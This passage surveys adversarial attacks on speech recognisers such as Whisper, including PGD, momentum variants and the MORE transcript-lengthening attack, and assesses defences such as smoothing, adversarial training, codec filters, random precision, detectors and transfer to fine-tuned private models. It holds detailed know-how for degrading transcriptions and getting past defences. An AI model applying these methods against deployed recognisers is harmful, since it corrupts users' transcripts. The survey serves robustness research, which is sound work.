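Olivier and Raj ran PGD on the language marker alone. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on one label out of 99, so the attack is much like one on an image classifier. The attacker needs only a wrong target language, not a transcript. Thirty steps were enough to degrade the transcription badly, while their attack on the transcript itself used 200. Each step also takes less computation because the decoder processes only the start of its output.

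The loss in this attack doesn't include the transcript. The errors arise because the decoder continues from a false language marker. Whisper's training makes a false marker especially harmful. Radford and colleagues automatically checked that each transcript was in the same language as its audio and discarded pairs that didn't match, except for English transcripts of non-English speech, which they used as translation examples. The training data therefore contained few transcription examples in which the marker differed from the spoken language. Given a false marker, the decoder may translate the speech or produce words in the wrong language that loosely match the sounds.

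An application that knows the language in advance can supply the language marker instead of letting Whisper predict it. This removes the attack's target, but the adversarial noise stays in the recording and may still cause errors. Supplying the marker doesn't prevent PGD attacks on the transcript. Olivier and Raj tried to defend against those with smoothing, which adds random noise to the input.

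### Momentum and variance tuning

Later work on Whisper borrowed two variants of PGD from image research. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR* (2024) applied the first, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), to speech. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, had introduced it for images. Instead of using only the current gradient, the attack keeps a running total g:

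g_{t+1} = μ·g_t + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α·sign(g_{t+1})

The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Dividing by it stops a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how much earlier gradients count, and with μ = 0 the attack is the basic iterative method.

In the two-coordinate example with a narrow ridge at x₂ = 0.53, momentum carries the attack further past the ridge before it turns back. With μ = 1 and steps of 0.04, the first step goes to (0.54, 0.54), as it did with PGD. The second entry of the gradient is now negative, but the first gradient still outweighs it in the running total, so the second step continues to (0.58, 0.58). The loss there is 0.530, compared with 0.562 for PGD after two steps. On the third step, the second entry of the total turns negative and the attack moves to (0.60, 0.54), where PGD also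 finished.

Momentum can carry an attack past a poor local maximum of the loss, but also past a good one. Dong and colleagues added it mainly so that images made to fool one network would also fool others. The plain iterative attack and MI-FGSM, the version with momentum, both succeeded 100% of the time on the image network Inception v3. When the same images were tested on Inception v4, the success rate was 22.8% without momentum and 48.8% with it.

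Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, added a correction based on the gradients at nearby points:

V(x) = (1/N)·Σᵢ ∇ₓL(x + rᵢ, y) − ∇ₓL(x, y)

Each rᵢ is a random perturbation, and V is the difference between the average gradient in the neighbourhood and the gradient at x. The attack, called VMI-FGSM, adds the V from the previous step to the current gradient before updating the running total, which makes the direction depend less on small local irregularities in the loss. Wang and He used 20 nearby points, so each step takes 21 gradients instead of one. An attacker could run 21 times as many PGD steps with the same computation. In their tests, transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4 rose from 43.6% with momentum alone to 71.7%, while white-box success was 100% in both cases.

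Neither variant was designed to beat PGD when the attacker has the model's weights, but both are meant to escape poor local maxima, which could also help in that case.

### Making the transcript run on

An attacker can also interfere with the marker that ends a transcript. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a universal perturbation that makes Whisper output nothing. In *MORE*, Gao and colleagues present an attack that instead makes the transcript both wrong and very long.

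The attack has two stages. The first uses 50 steps of PGD to raise the loss on the correct transcript. The second replaces this loss with two others. One lowers the probability of the end marker at the last position and raises that of the next most likely token. The other pushes the model's output toward a longer text. To create this text, the attacker decodes the altered recording, removes the end marker, and writes the result twice in a row. The attacker then lowers the cross-entropy loss on the doubled text, and decodes and doubles again after a fixed number of steps.

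Gao and colleagues lengthen the target text in stages, because aiming for a very long text from the start can make the optimisation unstable. Each stage doubles the current output, so if Whisper outputs "drop the car", the next target is "drop the car drop the car". Five doublings would turn three words into 96. The attack also relies on the known tendency of Transformer decoders to repeat a sentence they have just produced. In one example, Whisper output "and her voice" more than 100 times.

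On LibriSpeech at 35 dB, the average output of Whisper large grew from 22 tokens to 301 under attack. An earlier attack, *SlothSpeech* (2023), also lengthens transcripts, but Whisper was more resistant to it than two other recognisers in the *SlothSpeech* paper's tests. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, *SlothSpeech* lengthened Whisper large's output to 80 tokens.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their attack multiplies Whisper large's computation by 13.7. This is too high because they count every parameter in the model for each output token and omit the encoder's separate computation. The encoder has roughly 0.6 billion of the 1.55 billion parameters and runs once on audio padded to 30 seconds, which it processes as 1,500 positions. By the same rule of two operations per parameter and position, the encoder needs about 1,900 billion operations regardless of transcript length. The decoder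 adds about 40 billion for 22 tokens and 540 billion for 301, so the longer transcript increases total computation by about a quarter.

The delay is a more serious problem than the extra computation. The decoder generates tokens one at a time, and Gao and colleagues measured inference time growing almost linearly with output length. Even a few extra seconds matter for live subtitles. However, a transcript that repeats one phrase a hundred times is easy to detect, and Gao and colleagues suggest checking for such loops during decoding.

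### PGD compared with five other attacks

The same study is also a useful test of PGD. Gao and colleagues ran six white-box attacks on all five Whisper sizes, using 500 recordings from LibriSpeech and 500 from LJ-Speech, a collection of one person reading aloud. SAGO (speech-aware gradient optimisation) is the attack from *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR*. The table gives the WERs on LibriSpeech at 35 dB, using Gao and colleagues' method of setting the budget.

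| Attack | Tiny | Base | Small | Medium | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.7% | 4.9% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| PGD | 93.2% | 88.7% | 75.2% | 64.8% | 33.3% |
| MI-FGSM | 93.3% | 87.6% | 74.2% | 61.2% | 34.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | 87.9% | 93.5% | 73.8% | 60.7% | 29.8% |
| SAGO | 93.2% | 88.2% | 74.7% | 62.5% | 30.3% |
| SlothSpeech | 46.8% | 54.6% | 38.3% | 31.1% | 34.2% |
| MORE | 91.0% | 88.4% | 74.3% | 64.0% | 53.7% |

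Gao and colleagues cut each output to the length of the correct text and cap WER at 100%, so these figures cover only the opening of each transcript. If they cut by words, the cap is redundant, because turning an output of at most N words into a correct text of N words never takes more than N edits. The cut can lower WER substantially. For example, when the correct text is "stop the car", the output "stop the car the car the car" has an ordinary WER of 133% but a truncated WER of zero.

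One of their experiments shows how much the two measures can differ. When they used only the doubling objective, without the PGD stage or the loss on the end marker, Whisper's outputs on LJ-Speech averaged 270 tokens, while the correct transcripts had about 19. The truncated WER was 7.0%, barely above the 5.3% without an attack. Counting the extra words as insertions would have given a WER of well over 1,000%. Truncated WER is a reasonable measure of whether an attack spoils the transcription of the spoken words, but a poor measure of whether the whole transcript is usable.

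On the tiny, small and medium models, PGD does about as well as the other attacks. Gao and colleagues tested each model on two datasets at two noise levels, and on these three sizes PGD was never more than 0.4 WER points behind the best attack. Differences that small are probably due to chance. If WER varies between recordings with a standard deviation of 30 points, for example, an average over 500 recordings has a standard error of about 1.3 points. MI-FGSM did not consistently beat PGD, as Dong and colleagues' white-box results on images would suggest.

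The base model is a partial exception. VMI-FGSM produced the highest WER on it in all four tests, 2 to 5 points above PGD, although it was weaker than PGD on every other model size. An evaluator who ran only PGD would therefore have somewhat overstated the base model's robustness. Gao and colleagues do not explain why the base model differs.

On the large model, PGD clearly fails to find the worst perturbations. MORE reached 53.7% compared with PGD's 33.3%, and it led by 11 to 20 points in all four tests. Both attacks had the same L∞ budget, so PGD could in principle have found every perturbation that MORE did. SlothSpeech, which is designed to lengthen transcripts rather than make them wrong, also caused slightly more errors than PGD on LibriSpeech.

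MORE's advantage over PGD seems odd, because its first stage is PGD and its second stage doesn't try to raise WER. When Gao and colleagues removed the second stage in a test on LJ-Speech, the results on Whisper tiny matched PGD's to two decimal places. The second stage must therefore account for the extra errors on the large model.

MORE may have caused more errors than PGD simply because it took more steps. Gao and colleagues report 50 steps for the first stage but no total, and they don't report how many PGD took. The change of loss could also explain the difference. Once the transcript contains some errors, the second stage uses that faulty text as its target, which makes it a kind of targeted attack. In Armory's tests, aiming for a wrong sentence had also caused far more errors than untargeted PGD. Gao and colleagues removed parts of their attack only in the LJ-Speech test on the tiny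 model, where PGD had little room to improve, so their results can't show which explanation is right. Running PGD on Whisper large for as many steps as MORE would separate the two.

### Larger models

In all three studies, larger Whisper models generally had lower WERs under PGD. In the table above, the rate falls from 93.2% for tiny to 33.3% for large. It falls especially sharply between medium and large, by 31 points. Taken alone, that drop suggests that the largest model is robust in a way that the others are not.

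Much of that last drop disappears with better attacks. The highest WER that any of the six attacks achieved is 93.3% for tiny, 93.5% for base, 75.2% for small, 64.8% for medium and 53.7% for large. By this measure, the difference between medium and large is 11 points instead of 31. Whisper large still gets more than half of the opening words wrong at this perturbation level.

The remaining trend may be real, but it could also reflect how hard each model is to attack with PGD. Whisper tiny has four encoder and four decoder layers, while Whisper large has 32 of each. Olivier and Raj had earlier suspected that depth weakens PGD, and Gao and colleagues' PGD missed the most on Whisper large. Their algorithm also starts from the unaltered recording and has no random restarts. Olivier and Raj's PGD, with 200 steps, had reached 45.3% on Whisper large at a nominal 35 dB, 12 points more than Gao and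 colleagues' version. The two studies set budgets and count errors differently, so the number of steps is only one possible reason for the difference.

The models can also differ in training as well as size. After the first release, OpenAI trained a second version of Whisper large for 2.5 times as many passes through the data and added augmentation and other techniques to reduce overfitting. Shah and colleagues compared that version with smaller models trained without these changes, so part of its advantage may come from the extra training. Gao and colleagues list their model only as "Whisper-large", without specifying the version. A fair test of size would use models with the same training and increase the number of attack steps and restarts for each until its WER stopped rising. It would also include a targeted loss, since that may explain MORE's lead over PGD on the large model.

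## Speech defences tested with PGD, 2021–2026

A defence can lower a recogniser's word error rate (WER) under PGD by making the recogniser more robust or merely by weakening the attack. The most important evidence for telling these apart is whether the attacker computed gradients through the defence. The number of PGD steps also matters. So does testing with a second kind of attack, because gradient masking can defeat PGD without removing any adversarial examples.

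### Random noise and word-by-word voting

Randomised smoothing adds fresh random noise to every input. With a classifier, the defender runs the model on many noisy copies and takes the most common answer. If the noise is much larger than the adversarial perturbation, the noisy copies look almost the same with and without the perturbation, so the most common answer should rarely change.

A speech recogniser then has to transcribe speech with a lot of noise in it. With a standard deviation σ of 0.02 per sample, the noise on the ten-second clip from earlier has an L2 norm of 8, compared with 20 for the speech, which is an SNR of 8 dB. Olivier and Raj found in 2021 that this much noise raised the WER of DeepSpeech 2 from 9.7% to 63%, even without an attack. Fine-tuning the recogniser on noisy speech for one pass through the data lowered the WER to 16%. Without retraining, a standard noise-reduction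 filter lowered it from 63% to 33%.

Olivier and Raj merged the transcripts of a recording's noisy copies with ROVER, a program that NIST introduced in 1997 to combine the outputs of several recognisers. ROVER aligns the transcripts and votes on each word separately. Voting on whole transcripts doesn't help, because 100 noisy copies typically give 100 different transcripts. If three copies give "stop the car", "stop a car" and "drop the car", no transcript has a majority, but the word-by-word vote gives "stop the car". With 16 copies, ROVER lowered the fine-tuned recogniser's WER from 16% to 12%.

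They attacked 100 recordings with 50 steps of untargeted PGD and took the gradients through the defence. In the backward pass they treated the filter as if it left the audio unchanged, and they averaged each gradient over 16 noisy copies. They also ran the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack. The table gives WERs on these 100 recordings, capped at 100%, with σ = 0.02:

| DeepSpeech 2 | No attack | PGD, 35 dB | PGD, 25 dB | PGD, 20 dB | SNR of Carlini–Wagner noise |
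| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 8% | 63% | 100% | 100% | 27 dB |
| Fine-tuned on noise, none added in use | 13% | 46% | 83% | 100% | 15 dB |
| Fine-tuned, noise added in use | 19% | 35% | 64% | 77% | 8 dB |
| Fine-tuned, noise and voting | 14% | 34% | 60% | 77% | 8 dB |
| Noise, filter and voting, no retraining | 36% | 40% | 56% | 71% | 5 dB |

Voting mostly restores the accuracy on clean speech that is lost to the noise, and it adds little protection against attacks. Fine-tuning on noise accounts for more than half of the improvement at 35 dB but none at 20 dB.

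The Carlini–Wagner attack could still make the fully defended model output a chosen sentence with few errors, but only with noise about nine times as large as before, which anyone would hear. Smoothing therefore makes the attacker use louder noise in two quite different attacks, both adapted to the defence. I'm less sure of the exact WERs, because fifty steps is not many for PGD, and without the averaging the same attack reached only 29% at 35 dB instead of 34%.

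Whisper copes better with random noise than DeepSpeech 2 does, which makes it a natural candidate for smoothing. In 2022 Olivier and Raj tried two noise levels on the base model, with 200 PGD steps:

| Whisper base | No attack | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| σ = 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| σ = 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

The stronger noise gave worse results in every column. Even the weaker noise nearly triples WER on clean recordings, adding 6.2 points, but it lowers WER by 54.7 points on recordings attacked at 35 dB. If all errors matter equally, it is worth using only when attackers have altered more than about one recording in ten.

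Olivier and Raj don't say whether this attack averaged its gradients over the noise. Averaging made a difference of about five points on DeepSpeech 2, so leaving it out would probably not explain a gain of 55 points. But they tried no other attack on the smoothed Whisper, and the gain could well be smaller against a stronger one.

### What smoothing can guarantee for a transcript

For classifiers, smoothing comes with a proof. Suppose the model gives label A to a share p_A of noisy copies, and no other label gets more than p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no perturbation with an L2 norm below R can change the vote, where

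R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. The proof is only useful if one answer is clearly the most common. Transcripts rarely meet that condition, since the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length and each one has a tiny probability.

Olivier and Raj avoided this problem by turning transcription into a yes-or-no question. They picked a sentence s and a limit k, and asked whether the transcript of a noisy copy has a WER below k relative to s. If the answer is yes with probability p > 0.5, it stays yes more than half the time for every perturbation with an L2 norm below σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

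This guarantee is much weaker than the classifier version. With k at 20%, an attacker may still change one word in ten, including a word such as "not" that can reverse the meaning. The sentence s may itself be wrong. The guarantee also applies to transcripts of single noisy copies, while the defended system outputs the result of a vote.

Estimating p takes tens of thousands of runs per recording, which was too much computation for Olivier and Raj, so they certified nothing. The guaranteed radius R would have been small anyway. Even if the result were yes for all 100,000 noisy copies, that would show only that p is above 0.99993 (at 99.9% confidence), which makes R about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.02, R is 0.076, or 48 dB for the ten-second clip. A perturbation at 35 dB is nearly five times as large, so the only evidence of protection at that level comes from the attacks that people have tried.

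### Adversarial training with 7 steps and with 500

*TransferBreaker* describes adversarial fine-tuning as the most widely adopted defence for speech recognition. In this method, the developer continues training a finished recogniser on adversarial examples. A 2022 study by Joshi and colleagues combined it with a denoiser to defend a hybrid recogniser. The denoiser is a small network that tries to remove the perturbation before the audio reaches the recogniser.

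They first trained the denoiser to reproduce the clean recordings from stored adversarial examples. This alone offers little protection against an attacker who backpropagates through both networks, much as happened with the 2021 vocoder defence. They therefore trained the denoiser and the recogniser together on fresh seven-step PGD examples computed through both. In a second version, they froze the recogniser's weights and updated only the denoiser.

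The tests applied targeted PGD to 100 LibriSpeech recordings, with gradients computed through the whole defended system. The table gives WERs at an L∞ budget of 0.01. All the defended systems also added faint random noise (σ = 0.001).

| Defence | No attack | 7 steps | 500 steps | 500 steps, against the attacker's sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.5% | 63.6% | 97.8% | 40.7% |
| Denoiser alone | 4.6% | 40.6% | 94.1% | 55.4% |
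| Fine-tuned recogniser | 5.0% | 40.4% | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Denoiser and recogniser fine-tuned together | 5.2% | 12.2% | 62.4% | 97.9% |
| Fine-tuned denoiser, frozen recogniser | 5.7% | 10.3% | 25.4% | 100.1% |

The denoiser alone looks as good as the fine-tuned recogniser under a seven-step attack, but it is almost useless under a 500-step one. The gap between the two jointly trained systems grows from two points with seven steps to 37 points with 500. Someone who ran only the seven-step attack would have had no good reason to prefer either of these two systems, and would have believed that both nearly solved the problem.

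The attack used in training was also seven-step PGD, so the system with the unfrozen recogniser may have adapted to that particular attack, as image classifiers trained on FGSM examples adapted to FGSM.

The frozen version keeps its advantage against a 500-step attack by an attacker who knew the defence, and it raises WER on clean speech by only about one point. Its 25.4% WER is probably an underestimate, though. Joshi and colleagues tested only two step counts, so it is unclear whether the WER had stopped rising. They also kept the step size at a fifth of the budget, which is large for such a long attack, and the only other attack they tried was FGSM.

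At a budget of 0.1, FGSM damaged the frozen version more than seven PGD steps did, with a WER of 90% compared with 65%. This is normally a warning sign, but it is hard to interpret here because the noise at that budget can be twice as large as the speech and will do harm in almost any direction.

### Gains on clean speech that look like robustness

In *mixPGD* (Huq, Zhang and Hu, 2023), the attack used for adversarial training raises two losses at once. The first is the CTC loss on the correct transcript, and the second, which needs no transcript, is the distance between the model's outputs for the clean and altered recordings.

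| WER | Ordinary training | PGD training | mixPGD training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 28.8% | 33.2% | 29.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 69.7% | 39.6% | 35.3% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 75.6% | 41.0% | 35.4% |
| PGD from another model, 50 steps | 46.4% | 33.3% | 29.4% |

Huq and colleagues report that mixPGD lowers word error rate (WER) under attack by about four points compared with ordinary PGD training. Most of this gain comes from better transcription in general, because mixPGD is already 4.1 points better on clean speech and the 20-step attack adds 6.4 points to one model and 6.3 to the other. The gain is still useful, since ordinary PGD training raises clean WER by more than four points and mixPGD raises it by almost nothing. Only the 100-step test suggests a little extra resistance, with the attack adding 7.9 points to the ordinary PGD model and 6.4 to the mixPGD model.

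The defence only changes the model's weights, so standard PGD already takes its gradients through it, and going from 20 to 100 steps barely raised mixPGD's WER. The test setting is more doubtful, because the recogniser gets more than a quarter of the words wrong even without an attack and the perturbation budget is only 0.00004. If that budget applies to audio samples on the usual scale from −1 to 1, it is hardly more than one step of a 16-bit recording, and the ten-second clip would have an SNR of at least 62 dB. Even FGSM training did nearly as well as PGD training at this budget, as one would expect where the loss is almost linear. The results are little evidence of how well the defence would resist attacks at 30 or 40 dB.

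### A better-tested defence, for classification

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful evaluation of adversarial training for speech, but it does not cover transcription. The team trained large wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM encoders so that a ten-step PGD perturbation would change the output of every hidden layer as little as possible, with a penalty to keep outputs on clean audio close to those of the original encoder. For each task, they then trained a simple linear classifier on top of the frozen encoder, with extra training to move its decision boundaries further from the clean examples.

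If a perturbation moves the encoder's output by less than the distance to the nearest decision boundary, the model's answer cannot change. Stabilising only the last layer works much less well than stabilising all of them, because each task uses its own mixture of layers. On wav2vec 2.0, before the work on the boundaries, stabilising the last layer raised robust accuracy by 23 points, compared with 44 points for all layers.

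Mousavi and colleagues tested the defence at 30 dB with four attacks: Auto-PGD, two designed against this defence, and one that shapes the noise to be hard to hear. They counted a recording as robust only if all four attacks failed. For wav2vec 2.0 on a keyword task, robust accuracy rose from 5.5% to 67.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 92.3%. Averaged over three encoders and four tasks, robust accuracy rose by 50.4 points and clean accuracy fell by 3.2.

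One of the purpose-built attacks was stronger than Auto-PGD on three of the four tasks. Each attack ran for 50 steps with two restarts, and adding more of either did not lower accuracy further on wav2vec 2.0. This robustness claim is better supported than any of those for transcription. But recognising a single keyword is much easier to protect than transcribing a whole sentence, and it is not yet known whether the method would work for transcription.

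All of these training methods assume noise added to the waveform. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* instead alters learned speech features and turns them back into audio with a vocoder. It remained effective against several training-based defences.

### Training on several tasks and the CTC output layer

In *Hear No Evil*, Das and Chau (2022) trained one encoder for several tasks at once, which takes less computation than adversarial training. They hoped that features useful for more than one task would be harder to manipulate. Their encoder fed a CTC output layer, a decoder, and a classifier that distinguished American from Indian accents.

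They attacked about 1,000 recordings with targeted PGD, using meaningless placeholder text as the target and an L2 budget of 2.0, which is 20 dB for the ten-second clip. The table gives the WER against the attacker's text, so higher means more robust:

| Trained with | Transcribes with | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTC | CTC | 37.5% | 15.2% | 7.1% |
| Decoder | Decoder | 93.4% | 72.3% | 49.8% |
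| CTC and decoder | Both | 61.6% | 37.5% | 20.4% |
| CTC and decoder | Decoder | 100.0% | 81.3% | 63.3% |
| CTC, decoder and accent | Decoder | 100.7% | 85.1% | 67.0% |

Many recognisers choose their output by combining the CTC and decoder scores. The combined system was much easier to attack than the decoder alone, even when the CTC score had a weight of only 0.3. Das and Chau suggest that CTC models tend to make very confident predictions, which let the attacker override the decoder. Training with CTC but leaving it out when transcribing gave better results than never using it.

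An attacker who has the weights of the dropped CTC layer can still compute gradients through it. In Olivier and Raj's 2022 transfer tests, untargeted noise computed from such gradients ruined the decoder's output. Das and Chau measured only targeted attacks through the output layers in use, so their advice to drop CTC may not help against an attacker who only wants to cause errors.

Training on all three tasks seems to slow the attack rather than stop it. After 2,000 steps, the attack had got about as far against that system as it had against the plain decoder after roughly 1,200. The WER was still falling in every row, and Das and Chau tested only PGD. The defence did not reduce accuracy on clean speech. Adding the accent task to the decoder lowered clean WER slightly, from 16.6% to 15.9%.

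### Neural codecs as a filter

A neural codec compresses speech by replacing each piece of its internal representation with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, then encoding the remaining error with a second codebook, and so on. This rounding is meant to remove adversarial noise. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, put three such codecs in front of Whisper base and ran 100-step attacks on it.

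The codecs worked well as a defence when the attacker ignored them. At an L∞ budget of 0.001, PGD raised the undefended model's word error rate (WER) from 5.3% to 38.5%. The codecs reduced it to between 8.9% and 11.1%, while MP3 compression reduced it only to 19.6%.

Choosing a codebook entry is a kind of rounding, so gradients taken through the codec are zero. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) avoids this by treating the whole codec, in the backward pass, as if it left the audio unchanged. With this attack at a budget of 0.005, the word error rate (WER) was only about 7%. The attack did less damage than one that ignored the codec and had a fifth of the budget, so it must have been failing.

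Prescott and colleagues then replaced the hard choice of codebook entry with a weighted average during the attack. Suppose a value of 0.4 has to be rounded to 0 or 1. The real codec always picks 0. The softened version averages the two entries, using weights that change with the input. For 0.4, the weight on 1 falls from 0.45 to 0.12 as the attack sharpens the choice. The final test always uses the real codec.

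The new attack generally caused the most errors of the three. A medium number of codebooks had seemed best under plain PGD, but that advantage largely disappeared under the new attack. The 7% figure is an artefact of a poor gradient, though the codecs still protect against an attacker who doesn't know about them.

### Random numerical precision

Models can run in several number formats, such as 32-bit and two kinds of 16-bit arithmetic, which round slightly differently. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial examples made in one format often fail in another, so their defence picks a format at random for each input. For most models, this barely affects performance on clean speech. In the worst case, the WER of an encoder-decoder trained in one of the 16-bit formats rose from 2.9% to 3.8%.

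The defence was tested with the Carlini–Wagner attack and a psychoacoustic variant, both targeted and run for 4,000 steps, but not with PGD. On a Whisper model trained in 32-bit arithmetic, the Carlini–Wagner attack always produced the exact target sentence when the model ran in the number format the attack was made for. When the format was chosen at random, the attack failed 44% of the time. An example that always works in one of three formats must succeed at least a third of the time, and an attacker who can submit it repeatedly needs only one success. An attack that doesn't produce the target sentence may still make the transcript wrong.

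The choice of attack probably makes the defence look stronger than it is. Carlini–Wagner reduces the noise until the attack only just works, so a small rounding difference can make it fail. PGD uses its whole noise budget to push the loss as far as possible, so its examples may well be less fragile.

To simulate an attacker who knows the defence, Pizarro and colleagues averaged the loss over all three formats. After 1,000 steps, every attack produced the exact target sentence, with noise only about 1 to 2 dB louder than before on the same models. Random precision therefore does not protect against an informed attacker.

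### Detecting an attack

The same rounding differences can also be used to detect attacks, by flagging a recording when its transcripts in the three formats differ too much. Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random clean recording. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The precision detector scored between 0.75 and 0.98 against ordinary attacks on English speech. Against the attack that covered all three formats, tested on German CTC models, it scored 0.47 to 0.48.

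Pizarro and colleagues also combined it with a detector that measures how uncertain the model is about each token. The informed attacker still got the target sentence every time and could reduce detection by the strongest combination to chance, but only with noise between about −0.5 and 4 dB, averaged frame by frame. The combination therefore forces the attacker to use loud noise, at least with the attack they used. That helps where a person is listening, but much less on a platform that transcribes uploads automatically.

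Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, look for signs of attack in the network's internal representations instead. They use local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with the radius. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line, and quadruples it if they lie on a flat surface. Adversarial noise tends to raise this dimension, especially in the early layers. A simple classifier uses one value from each of 12 layers to separate attacked recordings from ones with ordinary noise at the same SNR.

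They ran 300 steps of untargeted PGD, either on the transcription loss or on the encoder's output. For WavLM the results were as follows, where an attack succeeds if it raises WER by at least 20 points, to 30% or more:

| PGD on WavLM | Attacks that succeed | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcription loss, 20 dB | 28% | 0.97 | 20% |
| Transcription loss, 30 dB | 4% | 0.92 | 43% |
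| Encoder output, 20 dB | 73% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Encoder output, 30 dB | 18% | 1.00 | 0% |

The detector does worst where the attack mostly fails, so its weakness there matters less. The paper appears to have swapped the two attacks' success rates for wav2vec 2.0, since they contradict the word error rates it reports elsewhere.

Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues tested their detector under favourable conditions. They trained a separate classifier for each model, attack and noise level, whereas an operator wouldn't know which attack to expect or how loud it would be. They also didn't design their PGD attack to keep the dimension low. The dimension measure is a smooth function of distances between the encoder's outputs, so an attacker who knew about the detector could add the measure to the loss and lower it with the other terms. Nobody has yet shown that the detector would still work against such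 an attack.

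## Transfer, playback over the air and audibility, 2018–2026

In nearly all the experiments so far, the attacker has the recogniser's weights, knows the whole recording in advance and edits the digital file directly. Someone attacking a company's private recogniser, or a phone across a room, may have none of these advantages. If people are listening, the attacker also has to add noise they won't notice, and a norm or a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is a poor measure of whether they will. Some of these obstacles have protected deployed systems much less than others.

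### Why a chosen sentence rarely transfers

For a long time, targeted perturbations computed on one speech recogniser hardly ever transferred to another. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues studied why in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022). Earlier work had found almost no transfer even between recognisers with the same architecture, training data and random seed, whereas the 2022 paper's own tests on images found a transfer rate near 100%.

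On DeepSpeech the rate stayed at 0% whatever they changed, so they switched to a toy recogniser for the spoken digits one to nine. They trained five copies with identical settings, computed perturbations on each, and counted how often the chosen digit also came out of the other four. Then they changed one part of the design at a time:

| Change to the digit recogniser | Targeted transfer |
| --- | --- |
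| None | 42% |
| Trainable layers instead of fixed feature extraction | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent network | 88% |
| One label per recording instead of one character per frame | 99% |
| 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four digits in a row instead of one | 4% |

The result in the last row is close to what would be expected if each digit transferred independently. With a 42% chance for each digit, all four would transfer 0.42⁴, or about 3%, of the time. For 15 words, which Abdullah and colleagues give as the average length of an English sentence, the chance would be about two in a million. Longer sentences help an attacker who only wants to cause errors. With a 42% chance of spoiling each word, at least one of 15 words would almost certainly be wrong.

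Abdullah and colleagues concluded that real recognisers would probably remain safe from targeted transfer, since the features that block it also make them accurate. That conclusion looks too general. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) had already argued that some perturbations fail to transfer because they fit one model too closely, and that a perturbation's robustness may matter more than the similarity between the two models. Its example is CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in music. CommanderSong's designers added random noise while computing the perturbation, and the result transferred from a Kaldi model to a recogniser from the Chinese company iFlytek. Abdullah later worked with Olivier and Raj on *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*, which found that targeted examples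 transfer between models such as wav2vec 2.0.

### Private models built on public ones

Many organisations download a public recogniser, fine-tune it on their own recordings and keep the result private. Olivier and Raj's 2022 tests suggested that such models inherit the weaknesses of the public encoder. In October 2026, Nafez, Mousavi and colleagues measured this effect on complete recognisers in *TransferBreaker*. They fine-tuned Whisper medium, Whisper large-v3-turbo, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 and Meta's MMS on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic to make 12 private models.

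The attacker in this study has the public base model and the correct transcript but never queries the private model. The attacker computes the perturbation using PGD with momentum and must keep the SNR at 27 dB or higher. For the ten-second clip used in earlier examples, that limit gives an L∞ budget of 0.0022.

On average, the attack raised the private models' word error rate (WER) from 16.4% to 92.6%. The public models averaged 136% on the same recordings, so fine-tuning weakened the attack, but not enough to leave a usable transcript. When Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech instead of 30, WER under attack fell by only four or five points, to about 82%.

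This is the strongest evidence in the field that keeping a model's weights secret offers little protection against errors. The attacker must know which public model the company started from, but only a few are popular. An uploader also knows what the recording says.

### Training against the public model's weaknesses

Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning lowered the average WER under this attack to 42.8%. Nafez and colleagues' defence, also called TransferBreaker, lowered it to 27.8%. Its WER on clean speech was also slightly lower, at 18.9% compared with 20.3%.

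The main difference is where the training perturbations come from. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning computes them on the model in training, so it tries to protect that model in every direction. TransferBreaker draws many of them from the frozen public model, which is also what the attacker uses. Let g be the gradient of the private model's loss and b the gradient of the public model's loss, both with respect to the audio. For a small L∞ budget ε, the private model's loss rises by about

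ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ| in the worst case, and

ε · Σᵢ gᵢ · sign(bᵢ) under the public model's perturbation.

Suppose there are two samples, with g = (0.5, −0.3) and b = (0.8, 0.2). The worst perturbation raises the private model's loss by 0.8ε. The attacker sees only b, whose values are both positive, and so raises both samples by ε, which increases the private model's loss by 0.5ε − 0.3ε = 0.2ε. A developer who trains on the attacker's perturbation has to remove only this smaller increase, which leaves the model freer to fit the speech.

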